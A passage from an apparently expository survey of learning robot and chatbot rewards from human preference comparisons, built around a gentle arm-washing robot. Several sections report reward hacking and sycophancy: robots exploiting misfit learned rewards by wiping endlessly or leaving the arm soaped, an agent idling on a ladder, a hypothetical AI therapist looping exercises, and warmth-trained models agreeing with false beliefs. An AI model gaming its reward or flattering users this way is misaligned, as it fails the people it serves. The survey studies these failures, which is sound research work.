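With this bonus, the hand learned to press the block as quickly as it had without any penalty and built up the force gradually. The team then made the block fragile. An impact above 3 newtons ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. Policies trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. A penalty for breakage is closer to what people care about than a penalty for impact, but it didn't distinguish touches that were nearly gentle enough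 from much harder ones. Adding the graded penalty and the curiosity bonus solved this version too. With the same combination, a real robotic hand learned to press a foam block with low impacts, and its results on the fragile version were the most consistent of any method, although the team did only three training runs per method.

These are good results for one hand, one block and one aspect of gentleness. Training also required a curiosity term, which is unrelated to what a person values.

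### Scoring force, speed and contact on a person's arm

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is a simulator in which commercial robots feed, dress, scratch and wash a person. In the bathing task, a robot wipes markers off the person's right arm with a washcloth tool. The total reward is a task reward plus a preference reward, which subtracts a weighted sum of seven penalties. These include penalties for moving fast, applying more than 10 newtons near the place that needs help, applying force anywhere else, spilling food on the person and pressing hard with a large tool. The weights range from 0.01 to 1 and are the same for every simulated person.

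Penalising rough behaviour in the reward doesn't guarantee gentleness. In another task, robots had to lift a person's arm back onto the bed. They often did it with the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the arm and earned a large negative reward. The reward captured the roughness, but training hadn't produced a robot that could reliably lift the arm while respecting the preferences, and even the best one succeeded in only 8% of trials. Erickson and colleagues also limited the strength of the motors to make high forces less likely, so some of the gentleness in their simulator comes from weak motors.

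Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, created a much faster simulator along similar lines. Its bathing robot has to wipe 52 points on the arm, and a point counts once the sponge is within 5 centimetres of it and touching the arm. Any force above zero will do, so the task reward makes no distinction between a stroke of 2 newtons and one of 50. Gentleness enters only through a separate preference reward. By default the simulated person prefers forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and speeds between 6 and 14 centimetres per second, and each new contact after the first costs a little, which discourages poking. A force $x$ inside the preferred range scores 1, and outside it the score is

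$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x - c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ half its width. A force of 4 newtons scores 0.32, 5 newtons 0.04 and 6 newtons 0.002. After that there is almost nothing left to lose, so 60 newtons scores practically the same as 6. A robot that already presses too hard gets no push from this term towards pressing a bit less hard, and no warning that it is approaching an injury.

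Each of the two measures of gentleness also misses roughness that the other would catch. Huang and colleagues' penalty doesn't apply to a steady grip of 30 newtons, while Assistax gives a jab that stops abruptly at 3 newtons the full score for force. An engineer could combine the measures, but would then have to set more weights, ranges and curves. In Assistax, the robot receives the person's preferred ranges and weights as input. Real people usually can't say that they prefer to be washed at 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, though most could say which of two washes felt gentler.

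### What "which is better?" leaves open

When people say which of two robot behaviours is better overall, their answer reflects both how well the task went and how the robot did it, and the two can be hard to separate afterwards.

Suppose a learned reward is the sum of a weight for being cleaner and a weight for being gentler, and that in every recorded pair one wash is cleaner and the other gentler. This could easily happen, since pressing harder tends to clean better. If the person picks the cleaner wash 88% of the time, the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is 2. The comparisons can then determine only that the weight on cleanliness exceeds the weight on gentleness by 2.

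| Weight on cleanliness | Weight on gentleness | Predicted share choosing the cleaner wash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 88% |

The last row rewards roughness. It fits the data as well as the others, although the person may value gentleness but value cleanliness more. A simple fit that starts with both weights at zero arrives at this row, because every update raises the weight on cleanliness and lowers the weight on gentleness by the same amount. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, but comparing equally clean washes or asking which wash was gentler will.

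Robotics teams run into this problem. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts toast on a plate. In one recording, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula, as it should, but drops the toast. People have no obvious way to say which recording is better overall, so their answers are noisy.

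A reward model is also limited by its input, because it always gives the same score to the same input. If it receives only video, and a stroke of 3 newtons looks just like a stroke of 9, both get the same reward however many people complain about the harder one. The model may pick up useful visible signs of force, such as dented skin or fast movement, but a robot trained on such a reward could learn to move slowly and press hard. The model can fully learn gentleness only if its input includes the force that the person being washed can feel.

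### Teaching a reward what "softer" means

In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) give manner its own name to separate it from success. Their example is a household robot that should walk more softly at night. People may be unable to write a formula for soft walking, but they can watch the robot and ask for softer steps.

The robot's builders first rank clips of behaviour by an attribute such as "softness of movement" or "step size". A network learns to score the attribute using the Bradley–Terry formula, with "shows more softness" in place of "is better". A reward function then takes a list of target strengths for the attributes as an extra input, and gives more reward to behaviour whose scores are closer to the targets. Its training labels come from the attribute scores, so training it needs no more human judgements. The user watches the robot and asks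 for more or less of an attribute, and the software adjusts the target by a kind of binary search until the user is satisfied.

The team tested this on nine attributes in four simulated settings: a walking robot, a robot arm lifting objects, a car changing lanes and a snake. About 200 labelled clips were enough to learn a pair of attributes. The walking robot then needed about 4 or 5 pieces of feedback on average to reach a requested combination of softness and step size, compared with about 85 using ordinary comparisons. This greatly reduces the user's work, but the count leaves out the builders' labelling, which is worthwhile only if many users want to adjust the same attributes.

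Control was worst at the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. Guan and colleagues found that the network scoring the attribute was accurate even there, but the reward function failed to steer the robot to the requested behaviour. They find this unsurprising, because scoring softness takes one ordering of behaviours, while the reward function has to learn a different ordering for every possible target. This weakness matters for people with fragile skin, who need very soft movement.

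The word also has to mean the same thing to everyone. Engineers who rank clips by softness on a screen may understand it differently from the person in bed. The method lets users provide labels for a new attribute, but then they have to do the labelling it was meant to spare them.

### Adding a manner without losing the task

People often want a robot to change how it does a task it already knows. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on a few hundred new comparisons can make the model lose some of what it had learned about the task. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) calls this catastrophic reward forgetting and demonstrates it with a simulated robot that closes a drawer. The researchers fine-tuned the robot's reward model on 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. The updated model gave high rewards only in a narrow region on that side. A policy trained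 on it avoids the left, as requested, but might push the table instead of the drawer.

Their remedy is to freeze the original weights and learn a small correction. If $W_0$ is the matrix of weights in one layer of the reward model, the new layer uses

$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ has 65,536 entries. With the thin dimension set to 16, as in their experiments, $B$ and $A$ have 8,192 between them. $B$ starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged at first, and the new comparisons can then alter it only in a limited number of ways.

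In simulation, the correction usually preserved task performance better than fine-tuning did, but its effect on style was mixed. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, the correction had an average task return of 3,576, against 2,971 for fine-tuning, but a clearly worse style score (−94 against −18). With 400 comparisons, the correction did better on both. These are averages over five training runs that varied a lot.

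The test on a real robot arm is closer to gentleness, because the arm had to close a drawer slowly. With the small correction, it pushed the drawer 2.58 centimetres at 1.8 centimetres per second. The fine-tuned version was nearly as slow, at 2.3 centimetres per second, but moved the drawer only half a millimetre, so it roughly matched the manner without doing the task. None of the versions closed the drawer completely, because the spring in the real drawer behaved differently from the simulated one.

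In all these experiments, a program made the comparisons using a style reward that the researchers had written (they report that answering the real-robot questions themselves made no difference). The experiments therefore test whether a reward model can learn a new manner while keeping the old task, but they provide little evidence about whether people can convey a manner that nobody has written down. Slowness is also easy to measure, and it doesn't ensure gentleness, since a slow hand can still press too hard.

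### Separate questions about carefulness, speed and hygiene

Torne and colleagues asked annotators to watch two complete recordings side by side and say which was better on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness, carefulness or damage. The researchers listed the axes beforehand for some tasks. For the toast task, the annotators wrote their own, and 295 pairs of recordings produced over 1,400 judgements under 41 labels.

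One reward model learns all the axes. It is a pretrained model that handles both images and text, and it receives the name of the axis along with the video. The loss for a pair of recordings is the familiar one, added up over the axes $l_k$ on which the annotator expressed a preference:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen on } l_k \mid l_k) - r(\text{rejected on } l_k \mid l_k)\big)$$

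One recording can be judged better than another on speed but worse on carefulness, and the model can fit both judgments. The score at each moment also depends on everything the cameras have recorded up to then, so the model could in principle take account of the worst moment so far.

The researchers then train the policy to imitate recorded behaviour, good and bad, with each recording's scores included in its instructions. The usual method would combine the axes into one number and train the policy to maximise it. An instruction might ask for shorts to be folded with speed and smoothness scores of 1.2, meaning 1.2 standard deviations above average. After training, the engineers ask for high scores on every axis. This makes the policy less dependent on any single formula for weighing carefulness against speed, but someone still has to choose which scores to ask for, and a request far outside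 the recorded range may not work.

The team tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method. The table gives success rates for three methods: learning from preferences on separate axes, learning from a single "overall quality" preference, and imitating demonstrations and successful attempts. The single-preference method used extra comparisons to make up for having fewer labels per pair.

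| Task | Separate axes | Single preference | Filtered imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The paper's reported 38-point gain is the gap between 75% and the runner-up's 37%. The cube task slightly inflates this gap because it tests whether one policy can follow changing requests, which a single preference for one bowl over another can hardly teach. Without that task, the gap is still 33 points. The single-preference policies used the same kind of reward-conditioned training, so the question the annotators answered probably explains their poor results. Extra labels raised the average only from 33% to 34%.

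The evidence on carefulness is thinner. Torne and colleagues observed that robots trained only on success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, and they contrast this with their own method. But they don't give a separate score for carefulness, and their sample instruction for setting the table has target scores only for the four placements and for formality. The reward model in the real-robot experiments receives camera images but no force readings, so it can learn that a robot shouldn't drop a plate, but a firm press and a light one may look the same in the images.

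Asking more questions about each video needn't take much longer, because annotators spend most of their time watching. The team found that each judgement took a little over half as long when annotators made several per viewing. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. In the shorts task, annotators first looked at whether each fold happened at all, and later at wrinkles and alignment.

### Tone and layout in chatbot answers

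Sensing is less of a problem with text, because the reward model receives every word the reader does. Guan and colleagues suggest learning attributes such as how formal or technical an answer is. But readers usually judge only which response is better, and manner can affect that judgment.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *Does style matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) added each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's rankings. Length had the largest effect on votes, and correcting for style changed the order of the models, with some small models falling and some larger ones rising. The correction may remove some real merit, since a well-organised answer can be easier to use. The results still suggest that a reward fitted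 to such votes would favour headings and lists as well as substance. Length in particular has caused problems when training optimised for it.

Warmth is close to gentleness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, fine-tuned five language models on answers rewritten in a warmer tone. On tasks such as answering factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warm models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Training models to sound cold didn't have the same effect, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the results.

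The experiment didn't use a reward model or comparisons, so it isn't direct evidence about learned rewards. As with the drawer that barely moved, changing the manner made performance on the task worse. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only those would have missed the loss. A reward for warmth probably needs a separate measure of accuracy, taken in the emotional conversations where warmth matters most.

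### Gentle and rough versions of the same wash

Asking separately about a quality such as gentleness is useful only if the recordings differ in that quality. If every recorded wash is equally gentle, people's answers about which was gentler will be random.

The variation doesn't have to cover every combination. In one of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot places a nut on one of two pegs. The data contained fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. With separate axes for speed and peg, the policy learned to place the nut on the right peg faster than in any recorded example, which policies trained on a single preference didn't do. A robot that has seen both rough and gentle washing of a forearm might similarly apply the difference to an upper arm, although speed in a simulator is a much simpler quality than gentleness.

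A robot trained with too little variety of people can perform poorly with new ones, even when it receives their preferences as numbers. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained robots with five simulated people, chosen because they cared most about speed, and tested the robots with 625 others. Performance dropped with the new people, almost entirely because the robots adapted badly to unfamiliar preferences. The drop was much smaller when the robots trained with more people or with people chosen at random.

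For the care robot, the engineers would put a force sensor in the washing hand and feed its readings to the reward model. They would ask the person being washed which wash was gentler, separately from which was cleaner, and they would record both thorough and poor washes at several levels of force.

Rough washes are hard to label because someone has to receive them. A dummy arm or a simulator can take any amount of force but can't show what hurts, so the labels for rough washes would have to come from a formula like the ones at the start. Comparisons from real people can then refine the reward within the range that is safe to try.

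## What a choice between two behaviours reveals

To infer a reward from a person's choice between two clips of behaviour, engineers need a model of how people choose. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the total reward in each clip. If people compare something other than total reward, the fitted reward can be wrong, and collecting more comparisons won't correct it.

### Rewards collected, or distance from the best behaviour

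Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the partial return model, because a clip contains only part of the return, and give an example where it seems wrong. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

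The same thing can happen with a washing hand. Suppose two clips both begin with the hand coming down too fast. In clip A the hand keeps going, and the clip ends just before it hits the arm. In clip B the hand brakes and only brushes the arm. Brushing the arm has a reward of −1, hitting it has a reward of −10, and everything else has a reward of 0.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The definition uses the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, meaning the return available from that state if the robot does everything right from then on. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

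$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

| | Clip A: about to hit | Clip B: brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the starting state | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the final state | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 9 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose clip A 73% of the time. The regret model applies the same logistic curve to the difference in regret, and predicts that they will choose clip B more than 99.9% of the time.

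When outcomes depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was still a poor bet, so the purchase counts as regret. The model therefore assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

To find out which model fits people's choices better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each move subtracts a little from the score, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The workers then compared short clips of the van. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 54% and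 57% for the answer a person actually gave. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

With enough of this data, both models produced near-optimal driving, and the regret model did so more often with small datasets. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch it did worse than a van moving at random. The workers knew the reward because the instructions had expressed it in dollars. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people apply a reward they have been given than of how they judge a wash by their own standards.

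### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if a model of choice is correct, different rewards can predict the same choices. Knox and colleagues call a model identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every possible pair of clips of a given length, always lead to a reward with the same best behaviour as the true reward. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model can fail in three situations.

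Choices between two behaviours can reveal too little about what a person values if that person never makes mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who judges only outcomes, and always picks the better one, prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so their choices don't reveal whether to take the risk. Occasional errors would help, because people make fewer of them when the difference in value is large, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference.

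The second situation arises when behaviour can vary in length. Adding the same constant to every reward can then reverse the goal, even though it changes no predicted choice between clips of equal length. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each stroke until the arm is clean, so the robot should finish quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per stroke, and the best policy is then never to finish. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, the partial return model did extremely badly until they added a workaround. They suggest this problem may be one reason researchers often force every attempt to have the same length.

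The third concerns single-step clips, as in most language model training. Discounting has no effect on a one-step return, so choices between these clips don't reveal how much weight later rewards should get.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and Skalse and colleagues give a general test for when it is. A kind of data is sufficient for a given use if any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result. For finding the best behaviour, the test depends on which changes to a reward affect choices and which affect the best policy. The table assumes the partial return model with some noise, no discounting and clips of equal length.

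| Change to the reward | Predicted choices | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | Same favourites, different percentages | Unchanged |
| Add a constant to every step | Unchanged | Can change if attempts vary in length |
| Add a bonus for progress, taken back when progress is lost | Can change | Unchanged |
| Move reward between chance outcomes, keeping the average for each action | Can change | Unchanged while the odds stay the same |

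The third row is known as potential shaping. An engineer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as the number of clean patches on the arm, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, cleaning a patch earns a bonus of 1 and dirtying it again loses 1. The score must be zero once the task is over, so the bonuses in a completed wash add up to a total that depends only on the starting state, and they don't change which way of finishing the wash is best.

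The last row matters when a robot changes environment. Suppose a stroke is equally likely to be light or firm. Lowering the reward for light contact by 1 and raising the reward for firm contact by 1 doesn't change the stroke's average reward. But if a new sponge makes firm contact more likely, the altered rewards will give the stroke an average that is too high.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

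In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue that if people judge by regret but engineers fit the reward as if they judged by partial return, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and then behaving as well as possible, minus the return from behaving as well as possible throughout. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of its actions' advantages.

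Both theories predict a choice by adding up a number for each step of each clip and putting the difference between the totals through a logistic curve. The fitting procedure finds those numbers but does not determine whether they are rewards or advantages. Engineers call them rewards because they assumed that people judge by partial return.

If the fit is perfect, the mistake does no harm. In a task without chance or discounting, the advantage of a step is

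$$A^* = R(s, a, s') + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which is the original reward with potential shaping, using the value of each state as its score. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same. They offer this as a reason why the usual method works so well in practice despite its poor theory of choice. Reinforcement learning even becomes unnecessary, since the robot could simply take whichever action has the highest number.

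Real fits contain errors that can matter a great deal when the function serves as a reward. Suppose that wiping an already clean patch back and forth should score below zero, but the fit gives it 0.1 per stroke. A robot trained to maximise the total would wipe that patch forever. If the best available score is slightly negative everywhere, the robot can do better by ending the task early, even with a bad outcome. To correct this, Knox and colleagues subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, so that the best action always scores exactly 0. In 90 small grid worlds, training on the corrected function gave the same results as taking the highest-scoring action.

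They also apply this to chatbots. A conversation has many turns, but the usual training treats each response as if nothing followed it, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This is odd if the learned score is a reward, because a good reply may have benefits later in the conversation, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes those later effects.

### When a means becomes an end

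Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a more damaging mistake. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice is the same in both.

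They show how much this can matter in a world with three states, whose rewards are 0, −1 and a large number $M$. Applied to washing, the states could be the long stretch between washes (0), an arm covered in soap (−1, because it is unpleasant) and an arm just rinsed clean ($M$). The robot can "move" or "stay". Moving from the stretch between washes leads to soaping only with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Moving from the soaped state rinses the arm, and the world then returns to the stretch between washes. The robot can also stay in the soaped state indefinitely.

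The person wants the highest average reward per step, so the robot should always move. It then spends most of its time between washes and gets an average of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M - 1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.97. Suppose the robot's reward is correct except that it gives soaping 5 instead of −1, as credit for progress towards a clean arm. Under this reward, completing washes yields an average of 1.03, and leaving the arm in soap yields 5. The robot therefore never rinses, and the person gets −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

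A small credit for soaping does so much harm because rinsing, which earns 100, also commits the robot to about a hundred steps of waiting before it can soap the arm again. Spread over the wait, that reward is only about 1 per step. In this example, any credit above 0.99 for soaping is enough to keep the robot soaping, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for a clean arm.

The standard fitting method can give far more credit than that. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. When a person compares two single steps from the same state, the starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. But the standard method fits every choice using rewards alone, so it sets the difference between those states' rewards equal to the difference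 between their values. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant if the comparisons connect all the states in this way.

| | True reward | With a little credit for soaping | Learned by the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between washes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm soaped | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |
| Arm rinsed clean | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Average from completing washes | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
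| Average from leaving the arm soaped | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |

A soaped arm is nearly as valuable as a clean one because it is one step from being clean. When that value becomes a reward, the robot collects it again at every step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the learned reward leads to this result whenever $M$ is greater than about 1.01. With longer clips, the fit recovers a mixture of reward and value, and the outcome can be just as bad. Another theorem shows that, however small the share of value in the mixture, the robot gets stuck for some large $M$ and small $\epsilon$. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a share of just over 2% is enough.

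This is consistent with the finding that an exact advantage is a harmless substitute for the reward, because an advantage subtracts the value of the state where a step begins. Leaving the arm in soap would have an advantage of −1.97 per step, so a robot trained on the advantage would rinse. In Marklund and colleagues' set-up, the learned reward depends only on the current state, so it can't include that subtraction.

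It is unclear how often this happens outside such examples. Marklund and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to use a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward is learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts and increases when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the system could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by moving on to longer ones.

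The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in, but they have no general theorem for this. They also say their definition of a mixture, an exact weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

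### Preferences and mistakes

All these theories assume that people choose reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be learned without that assumption. They treat a person's behaviour, which is all an observer sees, as the result of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors.

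Suppose a person always chooses a brisk wash over a slow one. They may want a brisk wash and choose well, want a slow wash and reliably choose the wrong one, or not care and answer out of habit. Each explanation pairs a different reward with a different planner, but all three predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any reward, there is a planner that would produce those choices. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

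Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this kind of ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. A realistic description of a person needs a reward and a long list of biases. It is shorter to say that the person wants exactly what they do, because that requires only a description of their behaviour. Any realistic description also has a counterpart of almost the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

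Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result is false in some contrived languages. Their argument that it holds in reasonable languages is only partly formal, but it is plausible, since adding a minus sign takes very little code in any reasonable language.

They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Even the Bradley–Terry model's modest assumption, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, rules out both the person who always chooses wrongly and the person who answers out of habit.

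Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't rule out the idea that people want whatever they consistently choose. On that assumption, if someone always picks the wash with more foam because they wrongly believe it cleans better, the fitted reward will be higher for washes with more foam. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with preferences, and other work that assumes people plan almost rationally, with random errors. Both approaches can correct some mistakes if their assumptions about those mistakes are right. The argument is therefore a good reason to state and check assumptions about human error, but not to give up on learning from choices.

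### Differences that people don't notice

People can also make mistakes because they miss something. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by changing the Bradley–Terry model to

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,(r(A) - r(B))$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing $A$. The multiplier $\beta$ measures how strongly the difference in rewards affects the person's answer, and can vary between pairs. If it is zero, the answer contains no information about the rewards. The term $\eta$ represents habits such as favouring the clip on the left.

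People may split almost evenly between two washes because the washes are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Suppose a gentle wash is better than a rough one by 4, but the force barely shows on video, so $\beta$ is 0.05. The log odds of choosing the gentle wash are then 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and people choose it 55% of the time. The standard method estimates the difference as only 0.2. Xing argues that such hidden differences are especially dangerous because they include subtly harmful behaviour.

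More comparisons of the same kind don't solve this, because the answers depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward. Even when $\beta$ is known, the number of comparisons needed to find out which of two similar washes is better grows roughly with $1/\beta^2$, so half the attention requires about four times as many comparisons.

Uneven attention can also make the learned reward rank options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three options $A$, $B$ and $C$ have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are washes, and people saw the pair $B$ and $C$ close up but the other two pairs from across the room.

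| Pair | True difference | Attention $\beta$ | Log odds | Share choosing the better wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| $A$ and $C$ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| $B$ and $C$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, yet the standard method gives $B$ a higher reward than $A$. If rewards explained these choices, the log odds would add up, and $A$ would beat $C$ by $0.4 + 2 = 2.4$. The actual figure is 0.4, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs, and the method can only fit them approximately. $B$'s large win over $C$ raises its reward more than its narrow loss to $A$ lowers it.

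Xing looked for log odds that don't add up in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds could not be represented by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing also notes that pooling votes from different people and questions can produce the same pattern, so the pattern is consistent with limited attention but isn't specific evidence for it.

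Recording how long people take to answer might help. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. A single answer gave some information about which bar was closer but practically none about the size of the difference. Response times gave some information about size, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But judging angles isn't much like judging washes, and the experiment didn't include large differences that were hard to see. People might take as long over those as over a tie, or answer quickly because they see no difference.

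### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed how people choose so that their answers would fit a given theory, whereas engineers usually look for a theory that fits people's choices. They used a version of the delivery game and again taught people the reward, so that any change in their choices would come from how they applied it.

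When the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's choices moved clearly towards the theory based on that number, although nobody had told them to use it. This shows that people can be influenced, but displaying the numbers has no direct practical use, because engineers would need the reward to calculate them.

Training is more practical. The researchers taught one group of ten to work out partial return and choose by it, and another ten to do the same with regret. Each group's choices fitted the theory it was taught much better than an untrained group's did. In a new game, only the partial return training had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that working out regret while learning a new game was too tiring. Regret training also had less room to help, because untrained people's choices in that game already fitted regret closely, better than the choices of the group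 trained in partial return fitted partial return.

A better fit didn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, people trained in partial return gave answers that fitted the partial return model well, but rewards learned from those answers led to relatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems described above, which can leave the goal undetermined even when answers fit the model perfectly.

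The easiest thing to change is the wording of the question. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards partial return. The question about decisions shifted them towards regret, but with nine people per group the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Rewards learned from answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from answers to the neutral one.

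Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van had ended up, including any good or bad luck, but the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The researchers could detect this only because they knew the true reward in the game. Engineers who ask a person about washes can't check the answers this way, because the person's reward is what they are trying to learn.

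## What is lost when many values and many people become one number

Even if people answer every comparison accurately and the engineers have the right theory of how people choose, the learned reward is still one number for each wash. That number has to cover everything a person cares about in being washed and, if the comparisons come from many people, everything each of them cares about.

### What "better" leaves out

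Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that information is lost even before anyone fits a number. In decision theory, a preference is just an ordering of two options. It may reflect what a person would pick, what they like more, or what they judge best all things considered, and it doesn't include a reason. Abel and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

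Philosophers call concepts like "better" thin. Thick concepts both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give beauty, humour and health as examples, and "gentle" is another. Someone who calls a wash gentle is praising it and also saying that the pressure was light, the movements were smooth, and the washer slowed down near the sore elbow. Someone who is told only that wash A was better than wash B doesn't learn any of these details.

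When a learned reward leaves out the reason for a preference, the omission matters in new situations. Suppose a person prefers slow washes because fast ones hurt, and then the robot gets a softer sponge that doesn't hurt at any speed. A carer who knew the reason would speed up, but a reward fitted to the old comparisons may still score slow washes higher because the person always chose them.

One repair is to treat gentleness as a measurable quantity and feed it to the reward function, much as the robotics teams did with separate axes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a good start but too simple, because applying many of these concepts takes reasoning. To judge whether an action was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. Judging gentleness partly takes this kind of reasoning too, since a force of 3 newtons may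 be gentle on a healthy forearm and rough on a bruise, and a firm grip can be gentle if it stops someone from falling.

One proposal is to model human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide. Language models might supply rough versions of the concepts, since they have learned from text how people use the words. No experiments have tested this proposal. A large reward model might also learn some of the same structure on its own, if its training data included enough comparisons of washes on bruised arms.

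### A gap is different from a tie

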